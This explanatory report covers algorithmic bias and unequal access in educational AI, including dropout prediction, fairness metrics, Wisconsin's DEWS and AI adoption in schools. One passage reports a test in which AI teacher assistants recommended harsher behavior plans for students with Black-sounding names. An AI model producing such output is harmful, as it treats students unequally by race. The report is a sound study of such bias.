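# Algorithmic Bias and the Digital Divide in AI-Driven Education

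## What educational AI does and how it can widen a gap

Schools, universities and education ministries use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which students will fail, divide up money, mark essays, catch cheating, tutor students and save teachers' time. Two kinds of inequality can follow. Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in a system's errors or treatment that disadvantage a group. The digital divide means inequality in access to technology, in how people use it and who guides them, and in what they gain from it. Either can exist without the other, and a tool can help every student who uses it while poorer students fall further behind richer ones.

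### The main uses

A predictive model uses past records to estimate something unknown, such as whether a student will pass, while a generative model produces new text, images or code in response to a prompt. In *Exploring Effective Uses of Generative AI in Education*, Schleicher (2026), the education director of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies early-warning systems and traditional tutoring programs as predictive and chatbots such as ChatGPT as generative.

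Early-warning systems score each student's risk of failing or leaving school. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) explains that some of these systems offer the student help automatically. Others flag the student to a teacher or administrator. Ministries and universities use allocation formulas to turn records into a budget, a ranking of applicants or a grade. Automated scoring engines mark written or spoken answers, usually by predicting the mark a human would have given. Tutoring programs estimate what a student has already mastered and choose the next exercise accordingly. They may skip a whole module without the student ever knowing.

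Institutions also use AI to run their operations. Eynon's *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education* lists exam proctoring (software that watches students during a test), plagiarism detection and the transcription of lectures. Generative tools have added a great deal of everyday use. According to the OECD (2026), 37% of lower secondary teachers used AI for their job in 2024. The 1,254 American school principals surveyed in *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) reported that students mainly used AI for homework help and writing, and staff for lesson plans and administrative work.

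### Counting a system's errors

People use "bias" loosely. Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, cite a 1996 definition by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in which a biased computer system discriminates "systematically and unfairly" against some people in favour of others. Baker and Hawn use a narrower definition, in which a model is biased if it performs substantially better or worse for one group than for another. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, uses a broader one that includes unjust outcomes arising at any stage, from the choice of problem to the use of the finished product. She also reports the objection that the term "bias" makes racism or ableism look like a technical accident for which nobody is responsible. That objection has force, but the narrow definition has a large practical advantage, because anyone with the records can check for bias by counting.

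Take a hypothetical early-warning system that scores 1,000 students, of whom 200 will in fact leave school. It flags 250 students: 150 of the 200 leavers, and 100 of the 800 who would have stayed. Those 100 are false positives, or false alarms, like a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast. The 50 leavers without a flag are false negatives, fires that set off no alarm. The false positive rate is the share of people without a condition whom a system wrongly flags as having it, here 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom the system fails to flag, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. (It is easy to confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. That share is 100 out of 250, or 40%.)

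The figures so far show that the system is mediocre, but not whether it is biased. If 500 of the 800 stayers come from richer families and the system flags 40 of them, while it flags 60 of the 300 from poorer families, the overall rate is still 12.5%, but the rate is 8% for the richer students and 20% for the poorer ones. Whether the extra flags do harm depends on what the school does next. If it gives flagged students a free tutor, the concern is the students the system missed, but if it places them in a lower track, the concern is those flagged by mistake.

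Another check, calibration, tests whether a given risk score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. In a calibrated system, about 30 of every 100 students with a score of 30% leave, whether they are rich or poor. Such a system can still produce more false alarms for one group.

Deleting race or income from the data is not enough to prevent bias, because the data can still contain proxies. A proxy is either a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters or a variable that indirectly reveals group membership. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of a college that wants to admit applicants who will succeed. The college cannot measure success, so it predicts grade averages, which carry any prejudice of the people who gave the grades. It might also use results from Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level classes that some American high schools, disproportionately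 in low-income districts, do not offer. The model would then rank poor applicants lower even without data on their income.

American law calls this result disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice affects protected groups unequally, whether or not anyone intended it to. Disparate treatment means that the rule itself refers to the protected trait, such as race. Kizilcec and Lee conclude that most unfair algorithms create disparate impact, since their makers seldom set out to discriminate.

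### Access, use and outcomes

In its oldest sense, "digital divide" means unequal access to equipment. Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, cite a 2015 American survey in which 5% of families with children had no computer, not even a handheld one, and 15% had no internet subscription. The quality of access also varied. Among children who could go online only through a mobile device, 35% often used the internet to learn about things that interested them, compared with 52% of those with a desktop or laptop.

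*Second-Level Digital Divide* (Hargittai, 2002) shifted the question from whether people have equipment to how skillfully they use it, which is the second level of the divide. Hargittai gave search tasks to a random sample of people in a suburban American county who already used the internet, so access could not explain the results. Participants still differed widely in whether they could find things and how long it took them. Older people did worse, people with more experience did better, and gender explained little.

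The third level of the digital divide concerns outcomes. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The third-level digital divide*, measured what a representative sample of the Dutch population gained from being online. People of higher social status gained more in several important areas of life, and more extensive internet use did not explain the difference. Van Deursen and van Dijk (2013), in *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage*, found that Dutch people with little education spent more of their spare time online than the highly educated did. These surveys covered general internet use before chatbots, so they cannot show how pupils fare with AI, but they do show why counting logins is a poor way to measure how much pupils benefit.

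In schools, the use level depends heavily on adults. Campos and Singleton therefore separate adoption, which is any use of AI in a school, from integration, which adds the training, rules, guidance and teaching routines that support that use. A school where every teacher has tried a chatbot but nobody has been trained has adopted AI but barely integrated it.

### Why removing one problem can leave the other

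A tutoring program could be equally accurate for every group but priced so that only well-funded schools could afford it. An audit of its errors would find nothing wrong, yet poor students would get nothing from it. If the education ministry bought a licence for every school, access would be equal. But if the ministry also bought every school an essay-scoring engine that marks down a dialect common in poor neighbourhoods, the engine would mark more students unfairly as schools used it more widely.

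Results can be unequal even when the model is accurate for everyone and everyone has access to it. Holstein and Doroudi describe two classroom dashboards that use the same estimates of what students know but present them to the teacher differently. One design leads teachers to question their beliefs about a student's ability, while the other makes them feel confirmed in those beliefs, including the wrong ones. Both dashboards would have the same error count, because the difference arises after the prediction.

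The two problems also worsen each other. Students with little access to learning software produce little data, and Baker and Hawn, following Holstein and Doroudi, note that models then tend to work less well for them. A government that closes the access gap might in time reduce this kind of bias too, provided developers retrain their models on the new users' data.

### How everyone can gain while the gap grows

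An innovation can widen inequity even when everyone benefits from it. Kizilcec and Lee consider an innovation that benefits both an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. If the disadvantaged group gains more, the gap closes, which is the only outcome they call "equity." If both gain the same amount, the gap stays the same, which they call "equality of impact." If the advantaged group gains more, the gap widens, and they report that most studies of educational technology fit this pattern.

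To compare changes in a gap across different tests, researchers use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. A gain of 0.20 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, while a gain of 0.05 SD would move the same student to about the 52nd.

The arithmetic takes one line:

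average gain of a group = share of the group who use the tool × average effect on those users

The change in the gap is the advantaged group's average gain minus the disadvantaged group's. "Disadvantaged students" here means students from low-income households or high-poverty schools, though studies measure this differently. American studies often use eligibility for subsidised lunches, while Campos and Singleton use neighbourhood income for private schools, where lunch data do not exist.

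The following numbers are hypothetical.

| Group | Share who use the tool | Average effect on users | Average gain for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged students | 60% | 0.20 SD | 0.12 SD |
| Disadvantaged students | 80% | 0.05 SD | 0.04 SD |

Both groups gain, and disadvantaged students use the tool more, but the gap still grows by 0.08 SD. A ministry that looked only at usage might judge the tool a success and try to raise use among disadvantaged students to 100%. That would raise their average gain to 0.05 SD, and the gap would still grow by 0.07 SD. To hold the gap steady at 80% use, the effect on disadvantaged users would have to triple, to 0.15 SD. Access is the wrong thing to work on in this example, but it could be the right one with other numbers. If both groups gained 0.20 SD from use but only 30% of disadvantaged students had the tool, access would explain the whole difference.

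The formula assumes that students who don't use AI gain nothing when their classmates do. It also uses the effect on current users, who may be the keenest, so new users might gain less. It doesn't show how much the effect varies within each group. The effect can also be negative, in which case more use means more harm. In a Turkish trial that Schleicher cites, students who lost access to a standard chatbot then did worse than students who had never had it.

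A wider gap matters even when every student learns something, because selective universities and scholarship boards rank applicants against each other. A student who gains 0.04 SD while competitors gain 0.12 SD moves down the ranking. Holstein and Doroudi take seriously the objection that it would be wrong to hold back strong students to keep a gap narrow. Part of their answer is that a program could give fast learners deeper work on the current topic instead of sending them twenty chapters ahead.

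### Two opposed expectations

Optimists expect AI to spread scarce expertise. A wealthy family can hire a good tutor and a poor one usually cannot, so a cheap machine tutor should matter most to students who had no tutor before. Eynon observes that promoters of educational AI rely mainly on this promise of one-to-one tutoring at scale. In terms of the formula, they expect a larger effect on disadvantaged users because AI supplies tutoring those users lack. The OECD provides some support for this view, reporting robust evidence that inexperienced tutors teach better with generative tools designed for education.

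Pessimists expect AI to work best alongside what advantaged students already have, such as trained teachers, prior knowledge and an adult who notices when a chatbot is doing the homework. Holstein and Doroudi describe a "rich get richer" effect in the classroom, where students who start out knowing more also gain more from the software. Eynon thinks the historical record supports the pessimists' view. She accepts that technology has sometimes reduced inequity, often where developers involved the people they meant to serve, but regards those cases as exceptions.

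Campos and Singleton give the pessimistic case a mathematical form. In their model, a school that adopts AI receives

payoff = standalone value + benefit of integration − cost of integration

The standalone value comes from easy uses such as lesson planning, which require no reorganisation. A school will adopt AI whenever that value is positive, and will stop there if the first bit of training or guidance costs more than it returns. Efficiency-led adoption means adopting AI mainly to save money or staff time or to reduce delays, and judging success by those savings. A school that counts only hours saved has little reason to pay for integration, because most of the benefit would be in what students learn.

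The model also assumes that better AI is more useful to schools that have integrated it. If so, improvements in AI can widen gaps without any change in who uses it. Suppose, in the hypothetical above, that better AI doubles the effect on every user, to 0.40 SD for advantaged students and 0.10 SD for disadvantaged ones. The average gains become 0.24 and 0.08 SD, and the gap grows by 0.16 SD instead of 0.08. But the assumption is borrowed from research on earlier general-purpose technologies, and the result for inexperienced tutors is evidence against it, since the tool helped the least skilled tutors most.

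Schleicher presents both expectations and describes AI as ethically neutral but used by teachers who are not. His point about teachers is reasonable, but the claim that AI is neutral is hard to reconcile with a system whose false alarms fall more often on poor students before any teacher has seen a score. His emphasis on the people using the tool does fit Campos and Singleton's argument about the divide. Their publisher, the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, suggests that whether AI widens or narrows the gap may depend less on who has it than on which schools can guide its use.

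## How the aim of saving money and time shapes adoption

The American school districts that adopted generative AI early did so mostly to save teachers' time. *AI Early Adopter Districts* (Dusseault, Sims and Berardino, 2025), a study for the Center on Reinventing Public Education, draws on interviews with 45 leaders from 22 districts and a survey of 17 districts. Districts usually began with tools that drafted lesson materials, adapted texts to a reading level or helped write to parents. About 80% were still trying out separate tools without a system-wide plan. The researchers chose districts that were ahead of others and overrepresented suburban ones, so the figures don't describe American schools in general.

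### Short of money and staff

Congress gave American schools about $190 billion in pandemic relief, and districts had to commit the last of it by September 2024. Many had used the money to hire staff, and when it ran out, they faced deficits or layoffs. Falling enrollment worsened the shortfall in states that fund schools per student.

AI is meant to get the same work done in fewer paid hours, but it also adds new costs. District leaders told Dusseault and colleagues that they had to pay for subscriptions and replacement devices just as the relief money ran out. Six of the 17 surveyed districts rated funding a considerable or extreme obstacle.

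Even a district with money may find nobody to hire. *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher* (Korchevskyi, 2026) cites 56,000 unfilled teaching posts in the United States and a UNESCO forecast that the world will need 44 million more teachers by 2030. School counselors, who advise students on courses and college, are scarce too. According to the Gates Foundation's *Doubling Down*, American public high schools average one counselor for every 376 students, while the recommended number is 250. Schools would need about 50% more counselors to reach that level. Software that did a third of each counselor's work would reduce the load by about as much, which is why the idea appeals to people who run schools.

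### How much time teachers save

In a 2025 Gallup poll that Dusseault and colleagues cite, teachers who used AI at least once a week said it saved them an average of six hours a week. About three in ten teachers used it that often. At those rates, 15 teachers in a school of 50 would save a total of 90 hours a week, which is more than the hours of two full-time jobs.

Savings on that scale could help disadvantaged students most. High-poverty schools tend to lose teachers fastest, and a teacher with less paperwork has more time for students and less reason to quit. Some districts have used the saved time to give students more attention. ASU Preparatory Academy, a charter school network in Phoenix, gives AI tutors to students who can manage their own work so that teachers can spend longer with students who need more help. Translation tools have helped teachers talk with families who speak little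 English, and some teachers set harder work once they understood what the children in those families could do. Many districts chose to start with staff tools because these seemed less likely to expose student data and gave skeptical teachers something useful early on.

The six-hour estimate may be too high because it comes from people who chose to use AI and kept using it. A randomized trial by the National Foundation for Educational Research in England, published in late 2024, found a much smaller saving on lesson planning. Some of the 259 science teachers, from 68 secondary schools, planned lessons with ChatGPT and a short guide, while the others planned without generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent about 56 minutes a week on planning, 31% less than the other group's 81 or so. Reviewers who did not know which lessons had involved ChatGPT saw no difference in quality. Both figures could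 be right, because the poll covered all of a teacher's work and the trial covered only planning for two year groups. Neither figure shows whether students learned more.

The body of strong evidence is growing slowly. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence, very few of them on teachers in American schools. By the end of June 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues had found 32 more, but only four of these tested tools for educators, and only one of the four was set in American schools. Walker and colleagues describe the earlier results as mixed for students and more promising for educators. Even so, districts have little evidence about the tools they tend to adopt first.

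### Who saves and who bears the errors

A district's payroll shows what it saves, but its accounts don't record the harm to a student whom software wrongly marks down or passes over for extra help. When Texas adopted machine scoring for state tests, partly to spend less on human markers, the state kept the savings while students bore the risk of a wrong mark. Economists call a harm or risk imposed on people outside a decision an externality.

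The same split can occur when a teacher uses AI to save half an hour. The nonprofit Common Sense Media used AI teacher assistants, a category that includes MagicSchool and Google Gemini for Education, to write behavior plans for hypothetical struggling students. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the tools recommended more punitive measures for students with names common among Black Americans and more supportive ones for students they seemed to classify as white. The test does not show that any teacher acted on such a plan, but a teacher who did would save the same amount of time whether or not the plan was fair.

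That teacher probably wouldn't notice the bias either. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media explains in EdSurge's *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (2025) that bias can be invisible in a single output and appear only when many are compared. To find it, someone has to generate many plans, changing only the names, and compare the results. This takes time, which the school bought the tool to save.

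### How a better average can hide a worse result

Suppose a school district with 900 majority students and 100 minority students wants to replace the system that decides which students get extra help. An error is a wrong decision about a student.

| | Majority errors | Minority errors | Total errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 100 | 10% |
| Replacement | 72 (8%) | 20 (20%) | 92 | 9.2% |

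Although the replacement makes twice as many errors about minority students, it makes fewer errors overall. If it also needs fewer staff, it looks better on both of the district's measures.

This happens because the average weights each group by its size:

total errors = 900 × majority error rate + 100 × minority error rate

Lowering the majority's error rate by one percentage point removes nine errors, while raising the minority's rate by one point adds only one. With the majority's rate at 8%, the minority's could rise to 28% before the total returned to 100 errors. If the minority were smaller, its error rate could rise even further without worsening the overall average.

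A district could still defend the switch because eight fewer students suffer an error, which means less total harm if every error is equally harmful. However, the district may have a third option. If the developer could get the minority error rate back down to 10%, the total would fall to 82, lower than with either system in the table. A district that looked only at the average wouldn't know to ask the developer for this.

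### Why hurried districts miss the problem

A small pilot might not reveal the problem either. If the district tried the replacement on 100 students in the same proportions, only ten would be minority students. At a 20% error rate, the system would have a 38% chance of making at most one error among those ten, which is no worse than the current system's average. To be reasonably sure, the district would have to include more minority students or run the pilot for longer, and either would take staff time and delay the savings.

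Some early adopters told Dusseault and colleagues that they lacked trusted reviews or time to test tools thoroughly, so they fell back on whatever was accessible and well marketed. Most pilots were not designed for multilingual students or students with learning differences. In some districts this was deliberate, because leaders feared exposing the students with the greatest needs to unproven software. The caution is understandable, but if a district later extends the tool to everyone, those students will be using software that the district tested on other students.

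Training is also easy to cut because it takes teachers' time now and the benefits come later. Sofia Gonzalez teaches English learners near Chicago at a Title I school, which gets federal money because it serves many low-income students. In her November 2026 essay *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?*, she describes colleagues who barely use AI and says that being asked to adopt it without training felt like another obligation. She worries that quick adoption without guidance would compound the problems such schools already have. Her account covers one school, but Campos and Singleton's survey of principals also found less AI integration in schools with more disadvantaged students. Not every district rushes. One leader told Dusseault and colleagues that the district was training "lots of people" before making purchases it might regret.

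### Software where teachers are scarcest

Even a mediocre AI tutor may benefit a student who had no help before, but it may leave a student worse off if it replaces a good teacher. Schools that cannot fill teaching jobs have the strongest reason to buy the software, and once it is running, a finance office may see less reason to keep advertising those jobs.

Korchevskyi, who founded a network of schools in Ukraine, argues that every child will have an AI tutor but only children whose parents can pay will have a human one. This reverses the usual fear that poorer children will lack access to AI. He cites a Pew Research Center survey in which one in five American teenagers from families earning under $30,000 did all or almost all of their homework with chatbots, compared with 7% of those from families earning $75,000 or more. The survey suggests that poorer teenagers already rely more heavily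 on chatbots, but it does not show that AI replaced anyone's teacher, and Korchevskyi's claim is a forecast in an opinion piece.

### Two rollouts that failed

South Korea's AI textbook program was rushed, though it was not cheap. In 2023 the education ministry announced digital textbooks that would adjust exercises to each student, partly to reduce families' reliance on private tutoring. It approved the finished textbooks in late November 2024 and introduced them in math, English and computing classes in March 2025, which gave teachers about three months to prepare. The ministry had already made the first year voluntary because of opposition, and about a third of schools took part. Teachers and students complained of technical faults, mistakes in the material and extra work.

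In August 2025 the National Assembly reclassified the products from official textbooks to supplementary material. Politics contributed to the decision. The program belonged to the government of Yoon Suk Yeol. The Constitutional Court had removed him as president in April, and the party that opposed the textbooks won the election in June.

The evidence for unequal harm is weak. Access to the textbooks varied widely, with nearly every school in Daegu adopting them but fewer than one in ten in Sejong. Sejong is a prosperous city with many civil servants, so its low adoption was not a case of a poor area missing out. The complaints about faults and workload don't show that one group of students was harmed more than another.

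In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, launched "Ed", a chatbot meant to guide each student and keep parents informed. AllHere, the start-up that built it, ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff in June. The district switched the chatbot off less than three months after the launch, having paid about $3 million. A former AllHere engineer alleged that the company had handled students' personal data carelessly. AllHere went bankrupt, and federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors.

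The district offered Ed first to about a hundred struggling schools, and most of the district's students come from low-income families, so any harm would have fallen mainly on disadvantaged students. The known failings concern money and privacy. Ed ran for under three months, so it had little time to affect anyone's learning. The clearest loss is the $3 million, which the district could have spent on staff.

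### The Gates Foundation's $400 million

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation, the philanthropy of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, pledged $1 billion over two years for AI in health, farming and education. About $400 million is for education, according to the Associated Press' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). One example is a tool that helps teachers rework lesson plans around the ideas their classes understand least. The foundation's reasoning, given in its *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), is that the market, left to itself, will produce AI designed by and for the world's richest people.

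Teachers responded cautiously. *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools* (Lake, 2026) reports a warning that the money could "end up widening" the divide it is meant to close. Some teachers pointed out that schools need resources to train staff. Siobhan Casey, a principal with 21 years in education, finds AI useful as a starting point for lesson planning, but she still has to check its accuracy and decide whether the work is hard enough for her students. Checking reduces the time saved, so a school that wants to save as much time as possible has a reason to check less.

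The foundation seems to share many of these worries. A spokesperson told Lake that it would test the tools in schools with many low-income students, pair them with teacher training and have independent researchers evaluate them before any wider rollout. In its strategy, the foundation complains that schools have adopted "too many tools" without evidence that they work. Gates has warned that AI could lead people to learn less, according to Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026). In *Doubling Down*, the foundation calls AI "not neutral by default," a more careful position than Schleicher's.

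If the foundation keeps these promises, it will have dealt with the most obvious objections, but two problems will remain. Tests run only in low-income schools can show whether disadvantaged students gain, but not whether the gap narrows. And the pledge covers two years, while schools will need to pay for licenses and training long after that. Speaking about global health, the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that efficiencies from AI could not make up for the billions that governments had cut.

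### The cost of saying no

Refusing AI can also hurt students. More than 6.7 million American students in grades 3 to 8 are over a grade level behind in math, according to the Gates Foundation's *Organizing our U.S. Program for the next two decades of education opportunity*. Most of them will not get a private tutor if their school turns down an AI one, so a ban may hurt poor students more than rich ones. Delaying AI may have the same effect. On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year pause on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 children.

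This argument only works if the tool helps and students use it. Korchevskyi notes that Sal Khan, who had promised every student a personal AI tutor, admitted in 2026 that most students weren't using his. Students who are far behind may also need someone to keep them working, which is a large part of what a human tutor does. For them, the fair comparison is between the AI tutor and whatever else the school could realistically provide for the same money, such as a few hours a week with a trained adult. If the school can neither afford nor recruit such a person, the case for trying the software is much stronger.

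## Predicting which students will fail

Many schools that can afford only a few hours of a trained adult's time rely on an early-warning system to choose which students get them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) cites a federal survey in which more than half of American public schools had some version of such a system by 2015. Colleges use similar software to decide whom to contact, admit or offer money, and Nevada has used a risk score to divide up school funding.

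### How bias gets in

A developer builds a prediction model from the records of students who have graduated or left. Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to estimate each middle schooler's chance of finishing high school on time. Every year the state trained new models on the five most recent cohorts old enough to have finished. The model that scored eighth graders in 2020–21 therefore used data on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. If a school had improved since then, its old results could still lower its current students' scores.

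Old records also group students who never needed help with students who got it. If tutoring kept most of a college's struggling first-generation students from failing, the records show that these students succeed, and a new model will rate similar students as being at low risk of failing. The college might then stop tutoring them. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Fairness Theatre* with the records of 168,550 first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. The college had run support programs for years, but the researchers had no record of who had received help.

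Next, someone has to define failure. The Ontario college counts students as successful only if they complete their program within the allowed time, so those who fail their courses, run out of money or transfer to another institution all get the same label. A tutor might help the first group and a grant the second, while the third may need nothing. Graduation is thus a rough proxy for need. Even when a student is likely to leave, the school may not know how to help.

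The input variables bring in more proxies. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the score drew on absences, days of suspension or expulsion, changes of school, test results, and the student's school and demographic traits. Three days of suspension put a student in the highest risk tier for behavior. A suspension depends on both what the student did and how staff chose to punish it. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) cites research on unequal punishment of Black and Hispanic students in American schools. Two students who talk back to a teacher in the same way can end up with different records, and the model will then score them differently.

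Training adjusts the model to reduce its total errors, so a small group has little influence on the result. Having few students from a group also makes the model's treatment of them erratic. When Gándara and colleagues repeatedly changed which students they used for training, the models' treatment of Black and Hispanic students varied much more than their treatment of white students, which barely changed.

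The finished model gives each student a score, and people choose the cutoff for labeling a student high risk. Wisconsin applied the label if a student's score plus a margin of error, usually about 3 points, fell below 78.5 out of 100. Officials chose that cutoff to put a suitable number of students in each category, based partly on how many the schools could handle, and about 11% of students were labeled high risk. A higher cutoff would have identified more future dropouts but also flagged more students who would have graduated.

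In the last stage, staff respond to the predictions. Wisconsin's counselors mainly used the labels to sort new ninth graders. The state recommended, but did not require, that they start with the high-risk students, and what flagged students received varied by school.

### Why the fairness checks conflict

Calibration and the two error rates are three ways to check whether a system treats two groups equally. A fourth is precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are correct.

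A dispute over a program used in American courts showed that these checks can give opposite answers. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were true, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved why: when two groups reoffend at different rates, a label that is equally likely to be right for both must have different error rates for each.

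Her proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. The base rate, p, is the share of students in the group who will fail. PPV is precision. The last term, 1−FNR, is the share of failing students whom the system detects.

The equation follows from counting students. In a group of N students, pN will fail, and the system correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the precision. That is one wrong flag at 50% precision and three at 25%. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1−p)N students who won't fail gives the false positive rate.

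In each of two hypothetical groups of 1,000 students, the system flags 60% of those who later fail, and half of the students it flags do fail.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will fail | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 60 |
| Students who won't fail | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 120/800 = 15% | 60/900 = 6.7% |

The system is more than twice as likely to flag a student who will pass if that student is in group A rather than group B. It is equally precise for both groups and detects the same share of failing students in each, so the gap comes entirely from the groups' different failure rates.

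Suppose the school insists on a false positive rate of 6.7% for group A as well. If precision stays at 50%, the system can wrongly flag only 53 students in that group, and so can correctly flag only 53. It would then detect 27% of group A's failing students instead of 60%. The school could keep detection at 60% by raising precision for group A to 69%, but that would require better information about those students, and precision would no longer be equal across groups. The second option shows that reducing one type of error need not increase the other, a point that *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes about courts.

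Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cutoff. Scores can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal: they are calibrated in each group, future failures have the same average score in both groups, and so do future successes. Even approximately meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to human judgment, so a counselor who estimated every student's risk by hand would face the same conflict.

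Not every gap an audit finds follows from these proofs. They show that some difference must exist but not how large it must be, and a bad system can do worse for one group on every measure. They also assume that the base rates are fixed. If group A fails more often because its schools cannot keep their math teachers, hiring teachers would shrink the conflict in a way no change to the software could.

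### Wisconsin's dropout scores

The Markup, an American news outlet, investigated DEWS in 2023. Its follow-up by two Wisconsin students, *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), reports that the investigation found the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white ones.

The three-quarters figure makes sense only if it refers to high-risk flags. Perdomo and colleagues, who had data on roughly 215,000 eighth graders, found that nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk ones. The high-risk label was therefore usually wrong, but it was still informative, because about 30% of the students who had it failed to graduate on time, compared with about 10% of all Wisconsin students.

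Many students labeled low-risk would also fail to graduate on time. Out of 1,000 typical students, about 110 were high-risk and 830 low-risk. At the rates above, about 33 of the high-risk students and 25 of the low-risk students would not graduate on time.

Perdomo and colleagues found a racial bias that seems to run in the opposite direction from the one The Markup reported. They compared groups of students with the same actual graduation rate, 80%. The white students had scores of around 35 out of 100, while the non-white students had scores closer to 60. A low score meant high risk, so a counselor working down the list would have reached the white students first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate. The non-white students were lower on the list because their scores were closer to their actual graduation rate. Low-income students and students with disabilities were at a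 similar disadvantage.

Both findings can be true if The Markup's comparison counts false alarms among students who went on to graduate. In 2019–20, about 25% of Black students in Wisconsin and 6% of white students did not graduate on time. As a hypothetical example, suppose that DEWS detected half of the non-graduates in each group, and that its flags were right 35% of the time for Black students and 25% for white students. Chouldechova's equation then gives a false positive rate of 31% for Black students and about 10% for white students. Black graduates would face false alarms at about three times the rate of white graduates, while Black students who were at risk would still rank below white students with the same risk.

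To test whether the labels helped students, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the high-risk line. These students are almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation at the line is probably due to whatever the label triggered. They estimated that a high-risk label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points compared with a moderate-risk one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the true effect could be large or zero. The estimate may not hold for students at much higher risk, because it applies only to those near the line.

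Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about a student's school and district, such as its size and the local income. Of the 11% of students ranked riskiest by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-level model. If extra help adds 5 percentage points to any student's chance of graduating, helping the students on either list would produce the same number of additional graduates, and the school-level list is much cheaper and doesn't require anyone's suspension record. The school-level model works because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

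The argument depends on help working equally well for everyone on either list. If help instead enabled, say, one in ten of the students who would otherwise leave to graduate, helping 100 students from the full model's list would produce 3.9 extra graduates, compared with 3.2 from the school-level model's list. Targeting by school also misses struggling students in successful schools. For about 10% of the students in the test, the full model predicted less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school-level model did not select them. Perdomo and colleagues reply that such schools have more staff time to spare. They also warn against applying their result to places with a very different geography, such as New York City.

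On October 12, 2023, the state withdrew DEWS and a companion system for college readiness. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction described this as a pause while it explored tools that better met the needs of staff and students.

### Errors in predicting college success

Gándara and colleagues tested the kind of model that colleges use, with national data on Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002 and later attended a four-year college. The models used 27 common variables, including grades, family background and type of high school, to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. Overall, about 77% of the predictions were correct. The table gives the results for one type of model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The last column can be calculated from the others with Chouldechova's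 equation.

| Group | Did not earn a degree | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | Predictions of failure that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 27% | 6% | 73% | 63% |
| White | 28% | 12% | 65% | 53% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 21% | 28% | 66% |
| Black | 44% | 19% | 33% | 74% |

An admissions office that used this model would turn away capable Black and Hispanic applicants more often than capable white and Asian ones. In a support office, the same model would mainly harm white and Asian students heading for failure, because it would miss about two-thirds of them. A vendor could still truthfully say that the model's predictions of failure are right more often for Black students than for any other group.

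An update, *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025), reported nearly the same rates of wrongly predicted failure. The rate was 20% for Black students and did not change for the other groups. Different base rates account for part of the gap, but Gándara and Anahideh also blame the data. College entrance exams predict performance less accurately for Black and Hispanic students, and colleges rarely record factors that may matter more for these students, such as campus climate or family support. The researchers built these models themselves from an old survey, so the exact rates at any college will differ.

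### What the technical fixes achieve

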